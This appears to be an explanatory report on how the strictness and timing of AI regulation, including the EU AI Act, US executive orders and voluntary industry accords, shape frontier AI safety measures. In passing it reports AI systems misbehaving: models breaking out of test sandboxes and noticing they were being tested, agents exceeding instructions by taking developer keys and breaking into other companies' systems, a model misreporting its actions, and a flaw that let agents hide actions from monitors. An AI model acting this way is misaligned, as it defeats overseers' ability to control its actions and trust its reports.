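# How the strictness of national AI regulation affects which safety measures are possible and when they take effect

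## What strict and light-touch regulation mean, and when a safety measure is in time

AI regulation consists of the laws, official guidance and agreements that governments use to influence how companies build and use artificial intelligence. For the most advanced systems, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, the options range from voluntary promises by companies to a complete stop on development. A light-touch regime relies on such promises, existing law or disclosure requirements, and does not block development or release. Under a strict regime, the government can refuse, stop or limit a model's development or release.

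A law lets a government require a safety test that it could otherwise only request. But the government must first pass the law, then find people who can run the test and agree on what counts as failing it, while the technology keeps developing. A safety rule helps only if somebody can carry it out and it takes effect before the danger it addresses arises. Whether a strict rule protects people better than a mild one therefore depends partly on when each takes effect.

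### What the rules apply to

Developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Laws usually identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

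The choice of threshold affects how many models the rules cover. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by a Washington think tank, the European Union places its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). California's threshold is ten times higher, and the developer must also have at least $500 million in annual revenue. In estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold and about fifteen between the two.

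Officials can use compute to roughly estimate a model's size before anyone has tried it out. To learn what the model can do, developers and outside experts run evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, or for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving the user. A pre-release evaluation takes place before the model becomes available.

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, to organisations it has vetted. TechRadar's *It feels like working with another staff-level engineer* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable for an operating system, and over eight days more than 1,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, wrote, tested and reviewed the code for a working one. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian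 news report, the independent evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the pace of the company's AI progress, though with large uncertainty.

That last finding bears on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human work. If this happens, years of progress could take only months. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as doing AI research without people, and forecasters disagree widely.

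### Five levels of strictness

Governments rarely rely on one instrument. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compared seven countries and the European Union on all their official instruments, because looking only at the best-known law can be misleading. Voluntary guidance may describe a practice in more detail than a statute does but carry no penalty. Japan has had a dedicated AI statute since 2025, but it works through guidance, information requests and publicity, with no penalties for private companies. The five levels below therefore describe instruments, and one country can use several at once.

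1. Voluntary commitments. Companies promise precautions, and the government cannot punish them for breaking the promise. Example: the safety commitments that 20 leading AI companies signed in Seoul in May 2024.
2. Duties to disclose, report and submit to audits. The law compels companies to publish safety plans, report serious incidents or let outsiders check their work, but officials cannot block a model. Example: a duty to report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.
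3. Approval before release, with stopping power. A developer must wait for an authority's consent, and the authority can suspend a model that turns out to be dangerous. Example: a licence on the pattern of drug approval.
4. Limits on the speed of development, or pacing. Companies may go on building stronger models, but more slowly. Example: a cap on the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making models more capable.
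5. A halt. Nobody may train models beyond a set point. Example: a ban on training above a fixed amount of compute, with inspectors watching the large data centres.

Voluntary commitments and disclosure duties belong to a light-touch regime, while approval, pacing and a halt belong to a strict one. A real country can be placed between the two by what its government can do to a frontier developer that refuses to cooperate. A country can have almost no AI law and still have strong but imprecise powers that it created for other purposes. In June 2026, the US administration issued an order that kept pre-release testing voluntary and, as a Hoover Institution paper notes, expressly ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. In the same month, CSIS reports, the government used its export-control powers to block access to Mythos and Fable for anyone who was not a US citizen.

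### Three kinds of feasibility

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law-review study of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, begins with two questions about any proposal. The first is whether compliance would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost, and the second is whether anyone can comply at all. The second depends on politics, administration and technology, and a proposal can fail on any one of them.

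Political feasibility is whether a legislature will pass a rule and leave it standing. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer frontier bills of California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. In *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), an essay that opposes both laissez-faire and early strict rules, Winter and Bullock judged that a treaty against frontier development had "no realistic chance" of becoming law in the near future.

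Judgements of this kind can become outdated quickly. In that same month, Anthropic restricted the release of an earlier Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and a White House committed to deregulation began to consider government review of models before release. Opinion had shifted within weeks, though the result was the voluntary order of June, which fell well short of a binding rule.

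Administrative feasibility, which Guha and colleagues call institutional feasibility, is whether the state has the staff, expertise, money and legal mandate to run the rule. It changes more slowly. Licensing needs a dedicated agency, criteria for who may hold a licence and standards for the tests. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same research, estimates that establishing these would take months, if not years. In 2024, Guha and colleagues saw no US agency with the position or the resources to audit AI. That gap has since narrowed. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had agreements with five companies to evaluate their models before release. Licensing would still require much more capacity than testing by agreement, because the agency would have to decide who may sell a product and defend its refusals in court.

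A rule is technically feasible if somebody can measure or verify what it demands. Guha and colleagues give the example of invisible marks that would identify AI-written text, which lawmakers can require even though experts dispute whether any method works reliably. Frontier safety tests have a subtler version of this problem. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic put it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to see whether it would break out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. A regulator could easily write a maximum for that figure into a licence, but would have only limited grounds for trusting the result. The new models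 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Some steps toward stricter regulation are harder than others. In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) argues that slowing AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. In both cases, officials must know where the AI chips are and what they are being used for. Rules based on reporting or liability for damage need far less of this monitoring. If Barnett is right, the big technical step is from supervising companies to controlling the speed of development, and moving from slowing AI to halting it is mostly a political matter.

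### The timing condition

Two delays separate a government's decision from a working rule. Legal lag is the time from the first draft of the rule to the first day on which an authority can enforce it. Build time is the time needed to create what the rule depends on, such as trained evaluators, technical standards or a way of monitoring chips. A safety measure is in time if

date of decision + legal lag + build time < date of the dangerous capability.

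In a hypothetical example, a government decides on 1 January 2027 to require approval before an AI model is released. Drafting the law, passing it and bringing it into force takes 18 months, and training evaluators and agreeing on test standards takes another 12, so the rule works from 1 July 2029. If a company trains a model in January 2029 that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the rule is six months late. To be in time, the government would have had to decide before July 2026.

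This calculation holds only if nobody starts preparing until the law is in force. If the government trains its evaluators while the legislature is still considering the bill, the two delays overlap and only the longer one counts. The rule then works from July 2028, six months before the danger. The date of the danger is uncertain, so suppose forecasters give equal chances to January 2028, January 2029 and January 2031. A government that takes the steps one at a time is ready only for the 2031 date, but overlapping them makes it ready for 2029 as well, which raises its chance of being in time from one in three to two in three.

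*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, arguing that being unprepared for a dangerous capability does far more harm than building evaluation capacity too soon. This is persuasive for evaluators and laboratories, which do little harm if they are set up before they are needed. It is a weaker argument for an early halt, which does harm from the first day.

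A dangerous capability arrives when the model exists, which may be long before anyone can buy it. This matters because, as Barnett explains, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models fit into about one terabyte, the size of an ordinary hard drive, so one government could hardly prove to another that it had deleted every copy. A model that speeds up AI research can also do so inside the company that made it, without being released. Requiring approval before release would not prevent that use, so a rule against it has to be ready before training.

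Before officials can decide on a measure, they must notice that something has changed, which takes time. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, writing about robots and jobs, counts the time until a change becomes reliably visible separately from the time institutions then take to respond. Liu sensibly treats the wait as over only when there is a new enforceable obligation, a formal review or money reaching people, not when there is a public statement or a preliminary consultation. For frontier models, this means disclosure duties have a second use. They can help a government learn enough to decide sooner, although they do not stop a dangerous model themselves.

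Legal scholars call the tendency of law to lag behind technology the pacing problem. Most of the experts in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on European AI policy, expected AI to develop faster than governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade. One respondent objected that the lag is not universal, and that regulation exists to set out the values and expectations that new technologies must meet. This is partly right, because a general duty of care can cover a product that nobody had imagined when the law passed. The objection is weaker where a rule depends on a test that has not been invented yet.

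Some rules can be useful even after harm has occurred. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts preventive rules, such as licensing and pre-release testing, with responsive ones, such as incident reporting. Responsive rules let a society learn from what goes wrong, whereas preventive ones require officials to predict harms and may forbid too much. Correcting a biased lending system afterwards may be good enough, because its damage builds up slowly. After a cyberattack on a power grid, correction may "arrive too late to matter", so a safety measure must take effect before the attack.

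The effect of a few months' delay also depends on when it happens. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the transition from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with about 15 for the first half of the rise in capability and three for the second, because better models speed up the research that improves them. These figures are inputs and results of a scenario, not estimates, but in any model with accelerating progress, capability rises faster in later months. A three-month delay in regulation therefore matters much less near the start than at the end, when it would span about half of the rise.

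A measure can also be in time and later stop working. In Gan's example, two rival countries agree to pause model development, but their stock of chips keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that secretly resumed work would need to reach the old frontier. The weaker side's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. This leaves each side less time to detect and answer a breach, so the monitoring needed to deter one becomes more expensive. After 18.9 months, it costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. Halving the price of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months.

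## How long a rule takes to have effect

A new rule usually passes through six stages: proposal, passage, start date, detailed rules and technical standards, hiring, and first enforcement. The European Union's AI Act has gone through almost all of them, and the date of each step is public. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers, schools or police forces use to make decisions about people. It also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models.

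### Proposal and passage

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists the steps that followed. The governments of the member states, which decide together in the Council, agreed on their position in December 2022. They reached a deal with the European Parliament on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal, but no company had to change anything yet.

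Parliament and Council used some of that time to improve the law. The 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service, they added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. If they had passed the proposal unchanged, the EU would have had its law sooner, but without that chapter.

In the US Congress, the division of work among committees often causes delay at this stage. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, because it covered subjects ranging from teacher training to safety rules for the largest models. The sponsors therefore split it up. Eleven bills cleared the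 House Science Committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee.

State legislatures can move faster. California's legislature passed SB 53, a disclosure law for frontier developers, within nine months of its introduction in January 2025, and the governor signed it that September. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had a head start because he had spent most of 2024 on a stricter bill that the same governor vetoed.

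### Start dates

Legislators usually leave time between passing a law and applying it so that companies can prepare. EU lawmakers spread the AI Act's start dates over three years. The bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the duties on developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

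For general-purpose models, the lawmakers also delayed enforcement powers until a year after the duties took effect. From August 2025, developers of the most advanced models had to notify the Commission about them and to assess and reduce the models' most serious risks, but the Commission could not fine anybody for failing to do so until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers signed a code of practice during that year, and the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, held technical talks with them about their safety work.

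The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems before they took effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in July 2026. It moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for those built into products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendments took eight months to pass and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the postponed rules would have started. To meet that deadline, lawmakers had the amendments take effect on the third day after publication, whereas the original Act had allowed twenty days.

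Some systems will escape the requirements for longer. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company that wants to avoid the requirements therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, more than nine years after the proposal.

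### Technical standards

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. For example, a developer must manage risks and make the system accurate and robust. In the EU, two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, do most of the work of turning these requirements into things an engineer can check. Companies do not have to use their standards, but authorities presume that a company complies with the law if it follows an officially published one.

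The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, seven months before the political deal on the Act. This early start could have saved years, but the standards missed their first deadline, April 2025, and then a second one in August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a public consultation on a draft went well, the organisations would skip the formal vote and deal with any remaining comments in the next version.

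According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the first of these standards became applicable on 14 October 2026, 41 months after the Commission's request. A week later the rest were still in development. The process is slow partly because it involves many people, from industry, small businesses, universities and campaign groups, and aims for consensus. A smaller drafting group can work faster, but it gives outsiders less influence over a text that will, in practice, decide much of what the law requires.

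As of October 2026, the European Parliament's researchers report, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. If it did so in January 2027 and the first one again took 41 months, that standard would apply from June 2030. In the meantime, developers rely on the code of practice, which independent experts drafted in about ten months. Following the code does not give a company the same presumption of compliance as following a standard would.

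The late standards raised the question of whether a rule should start on a fixed date or when the tools for complying with it are ready. Any government with a similar law will face the same choice. The European Commission's Omnibus proposal linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, but Parliament and Council chose fixed dates. A linked start spares companies from having to follow rules before that support exists, but it also means that every delay in a standards committee postpones the law. Some committee members work for companies that would benefit from the delay. A fixed date puts pressure on the committee to finish, although lawmakers can move a fixed date too, as they did in the Omnibus.

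### Hiring and first enforcement

Each EU country had until 2 August 2025 to name the national authorities that supervise the Act. Germany was among those that missed the deadline, and German consumer groups and regulators called on the government to appoint an authority (Kroet, 2025, Euronews). By 17 June 2026, according to a count by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, nine countries had named both required authorities, 12 had made some progress, and six had named none. The bans had applied for 16 months by then, but those six countries had no designated authority to enforce them.

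The AI Office, which began work in 2024, had trouble filling its most important jobs. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff but still no head for its safety unit. It also lacked a lead scientific adviser, although applications for that job had closed the previous December, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported. By mid-2026 the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. When the enforcement powers began that August, the two units mainly responsible for compliance and for the risks of the most advanced models had 71 people between them, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported. The office will therefore reach its planned size only after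 its powers have been in force for months.

Specialists tend to worry about the implementation stage. Respondents to *Governing rapid technological change*, a survey of European experts, broadly agreed that whether AI rules stay useful will depend mainly on good implementation and enforcement, and less on the technical details of the text. The survey had only 29 participants, very few of them from industry, but the AI Act's history since then supports their view.

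Even a well-staffed authority does not use its powers as soon as it gets them. The AI Office can demand information and access to a model, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or ask it to withdraw the model. But the European Commission describes technical talks as its preferred first step, and wrote before August 2026 that this would not change when the powers began. Formal cases also take time. For AI systems under its supervision, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it decides, give it access to the file, and set a reasonable period for putting things right. If a national authority asks the AI Office to take up a case, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. These steps protect companies against arbitrary decisions, but they also mean that a company could break an enforceable rule for months before anyone orders it to stop.

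### Five laws and orders compared

The last column of the table shows the legal lag, and the column before it shows only the time until someone first had to comply.

| Rule | First draft | First duty applies | Months to first duty | Months to first possible enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: original bans | April 2021 | 2 February 2025 | 45 | 51 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2 August 2025 | 51 | 63 |
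| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | 2 December 2027 | 79 | 79 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in products | April 2021 | 2 August 2028 | 87 | 87 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 | 22 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | mid-2024 | 22 January 2026 | about 20 | at least 32 for fines |
| US executive order of June 2026 | June 2026 | 30 and 60 days after signing | 1 to 2 | none against companies |

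These figures depend on which draft is counted as the first. The EU's chapter on general-purpose models was added after the 2021 proposal, and counting from the Council's position of December 2022, enforcement took 44 months to begin rather than 63. California's figure rises from 12 months to 23 if the count starts with the vetoed bill of February 2024. South Korea's parliament began discussing AI bills in 2020, but they lapsed when its term ended, and the new parliament started over in 2024.

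South Korea's government has also delayed its own enforcement. Parliament passed the law in December 2024 and left a little over a year for preparation. The government then promised not to impose fines for at least another year. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act within about three months, but the governor negotiated changes and did not sign it until December 2025. The law takes effect a year after that.

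The executive order is by far the quickest, partly because it requires less. Its 30- and 60-day tasks apply only to government agencies. An order can also impose duties on companies. In October 2023 President Biden used an older law, the Defense Production Act, to have the Commerce Department require reports from developers of the most powerful models within 90 days. His successor revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

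American statutes often leave the details to a federal agency, which adds another stage. The agency publishes a draft rule, collects comments, usually goes through a White House review, and may then have to defend the rule in court. In a 2009 study, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 16 such rules. They took about four years on average and ranged from about one year to nearly 14. The office chose them as case studies, so the average may not hold for all federal rules. In a 2012 study of workplace safety standards, it found an average of more than seven years, and the fastest took 15 months.

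These figures cast doubt on some of the dates in current proposals. The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor within one year of the law's passage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws. The draft would also create the system for licensing these auditors. If that system needed an ordinary federal rule, the government would have to finish the rule as quickly as the fastest of the 16, and the auditors would still need to get licences before they could accept any work.

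### Do stricter rules take longer?

One would expect strict rules to take longer, because they need more preparation and have more opponents. The AI Act's high-risk requirements fit this expectation, taking 79 months to have effect compared with 12 for California's disclosure law. So does the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, since most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

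Other cases do not fit this pattern. The strictest part of the AI Act, its list of banned uses, was the first to apply. In 2026, after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that this ban was part of the same package that postponed the high-risk rules. Negotiators agreed on the package on 7 May 2026, and the ban applies from 2 December, less than seven months later. The US government needed no new law to block foreign access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026, because it already had the power.

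How long a rule takes to have effect depends more on what must be in place before it can work than on how strict it is. A ban can be quick if companies can obey it without a certificate or an accredited tester. The makers of "nudification" apps, for example, know what they are selling and have few political allies, so a ban on them could take effect quickly. It would be harder to ban training models above some level of capability, because officials would first need a reliable way to measure capability, and some of the world's richest companies might oppose the ban.

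The largest differences in the table come from the type of legal instrument. An order takes weeks, a state law one or two years, and a law that 27 governments and a parliament must agree on much longer. But orders are also easier to undo. A new president can revoke one in a day, while lawmakers needed eight months just to change the dates of the AI Act.

New standards and institutions come next. The 79 months for stand-alone high-risk systems consist of 39 months to pass the law, 24 months of planned preparation and a 16-month postponement, so about half of the total came after the law was in force. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that earlier versions of a 2026 Virginia bill would have set up licensing for independent AI auditors, but the version that became law only has a commission study the idea.

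Political opposition is harder to measure because it can contribute to both of the other causes. In the preamble to the Omnibus, lawmakers give practical reasons for the EU's postponement, saying that delays in issuing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities would have made compliance much more expensive. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, denied that the Commission was backing down from its rules. However, TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also cites media reports that American and European technology companies had lobbied for looser rules and that Washington had raised concerns.

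The order of events supports both explanations. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines before the Commission proposed any delay. But EU leaders had already called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, five months before the first of those deadlines, according to the Council's announcement in *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Omnibus also contains changes that late standards cannot explain, such as a weaker duty to teach staff about AI. And because the standards are voluntary, lawmakers could have kept the original date and let companies find their own ways to comply. Most plausibly, the missing standards made the date hard to keep, and political pressure made lawmakers more willing to give it up.

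The new dates may not be final either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus was mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time, because the AI Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, companies will raise the same objections before December 2027. Lawmakers would find it easier to resist them if the standards were ready, but in October 2026, less than 14 months before the new date, only one was.

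## Voluntary commitments and government requests

A government that asks a company to cooperate can skip most of the stages that took the EU's AI Act years, such as writing definitions that will survive in court and waiting for standards committees. If the company agrees, the measure starts as soon as somebody can carry it out. Companies may agree because they share the government's concern or because they expect something worse if they refuse.

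The United States relied mainly on this method for frontier AI in 2026.

### The June order and review before release

President Biden's White House had already used this method in 2023, when it obtained promises from leading developers to test the safety and security of their models before release. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that let it examine models early, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements* (2026).

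On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set out a procedure for this kind of testing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain the steps in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a law firm's note to clients. Federal agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, uses the results to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days (an earlier draft allowed 90) before releasing the model more widely. After the review, the model goes first to "trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together.

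A developer that declines faces no penalty, but Levi and colleagues warned that it might be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or a place among the trusted partners.

OpenAI said within three days that it would take part, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). The procedure itself took about two months. Officials went through it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to the blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). In September the government had still not published the procedure, so outsiders could not see how the review would work, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

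The White House intervened before the procedure was in place. On 25 June, Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that it had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small number of government-approved partners. Both sides considered the model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and that he had told officials this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The report came 23 days after the President signed an order that expressly ruled out mandatory approval.

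In July, a White House official denied that the voluntary review had become an approval requirement in practice. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report based on CNBC's coverage, the official said that all cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* called the reviews "nominally voluntary".

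For GPT-5.6, Semafor's description is closer to what happened. The order gave no official the power to refuse a customer, yet OpenAI let the government decide who could have the model. Earlier that month, OpenAI had seen export controls on Mythos and Fable lead Anthropic, its closest rival, to withdraw both models. Restoring access took weeks of negotiations. OpenAI also regarded the limited release as a path toward a public launch, which suggests it doubted that it could launch safely without the government's goodwill.

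Still, these few requests did not amount to an approval system. A licensing authority has published criteria, a decision deadline and usually an appeals process, and OpenAI's customers had none of these. Companies were also unsure which part of the government was in charge, because the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order against Anthropic from the Commerce Department. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told CNN that the approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". He accepted that the government should be able to recall a dangerous model but objected to how it had done so.

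### OpenAI's pause in training

The June review concerned the release of finished models. In September, OpenAI went further and stopped training its most capable ones.

Amodei and Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, had already called for a slower pace of development that month. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that during the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. For example, some agents found developer keys for Education Department data, and others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report. The agents do not appear to have exposed anything secret. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of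 its latest models, its second pause in three months. The first followed a July incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Three days later OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had misreported its actions in some tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that a model that gives up less easily on difficult tasks is also more likely to overstep its limits. Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority.

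Together, these two decisions are the strongest voluntary measure so far. Shortly before its annual developer conference, OpenAI gave up, at least temporarily, a product meant for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The pause also covered training, which a requirement for approval before release would not cover. No American law required either decision.

OpenAI had said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, reports that the company blocked internet access, tightened its security, and then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that nobody at the company had known about, and OpenAI fixed them. Training resumed on 1 October, six days after OpenAI announced the pause. OpenAI described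 all this publicly on 23 October.

So OpenAI set the condition for resuming, designed the test and decided that it had passed. The test was serious, and among other things the agents discovered a security flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web depends on. But the test could not reveal weaknesses that the agents were unable to find, and a company with competitors has a reason to decide that it is ready. On 29 September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing in order to keep releases on schedule (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

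In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review separate from the pause. They reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

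### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI's decision on Astra, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a joint commitment at the White House. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its central section, in which each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It also has to make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
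2. An internal team. These employees check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator. An independent organisation assesses the same controls.
4. A board committee. Independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company chooses its own auditor. The accord has no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass their audits after very different tests. The companies did agree to meet regularly and work out shared standards.

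The accord also contained no dates. On 4 October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, and agreed with them on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is looser, since CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports only that the companies "will aim" for them to meet by the same date.

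Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, fully keep its promise, and still have no finished audit in the summer of 2027.

Even so, the accord could shorten the path to a binding rule. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the task force, is also considering mandatory incident reporting. If Congress does require audits in 2027 or 2028, six large developers should already have contracts with auditors and some experience of what an audit can find out. Part of the build time would then have passed before the legal lag began. There seems to be an equal danger that lawmakers will lose interest because the companies already appear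 to be doing what a law would require.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The accord's third layer overlaps with a promise two signatories had already made. On 12 September, in the essay where he called for a slower pace, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access, meaning ongoing access much like an employee's. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match this.

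Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff members now had such access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Transluce had reported in September that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this at the time of the pause.

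METR's staff have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. An examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic wants them there. They can tell the public that something is wrong, which would be unwelcome to a company under close scrutiny. Suitable evaluators may also be in short supply. METR is working inside both companies, and four more signatories of the accord need an outside auditor by the end of December.

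These measures started much faster than any law in the previous section's comparison, where California's SB 53 was the quickest at 12 months.

| Voluntary measure (2026) | Decision | First effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training | 25 September | 25 September | 0 |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | 12 September | 15 October | 33 |
| Government review procedure | 2 June | 3 August | 62 |
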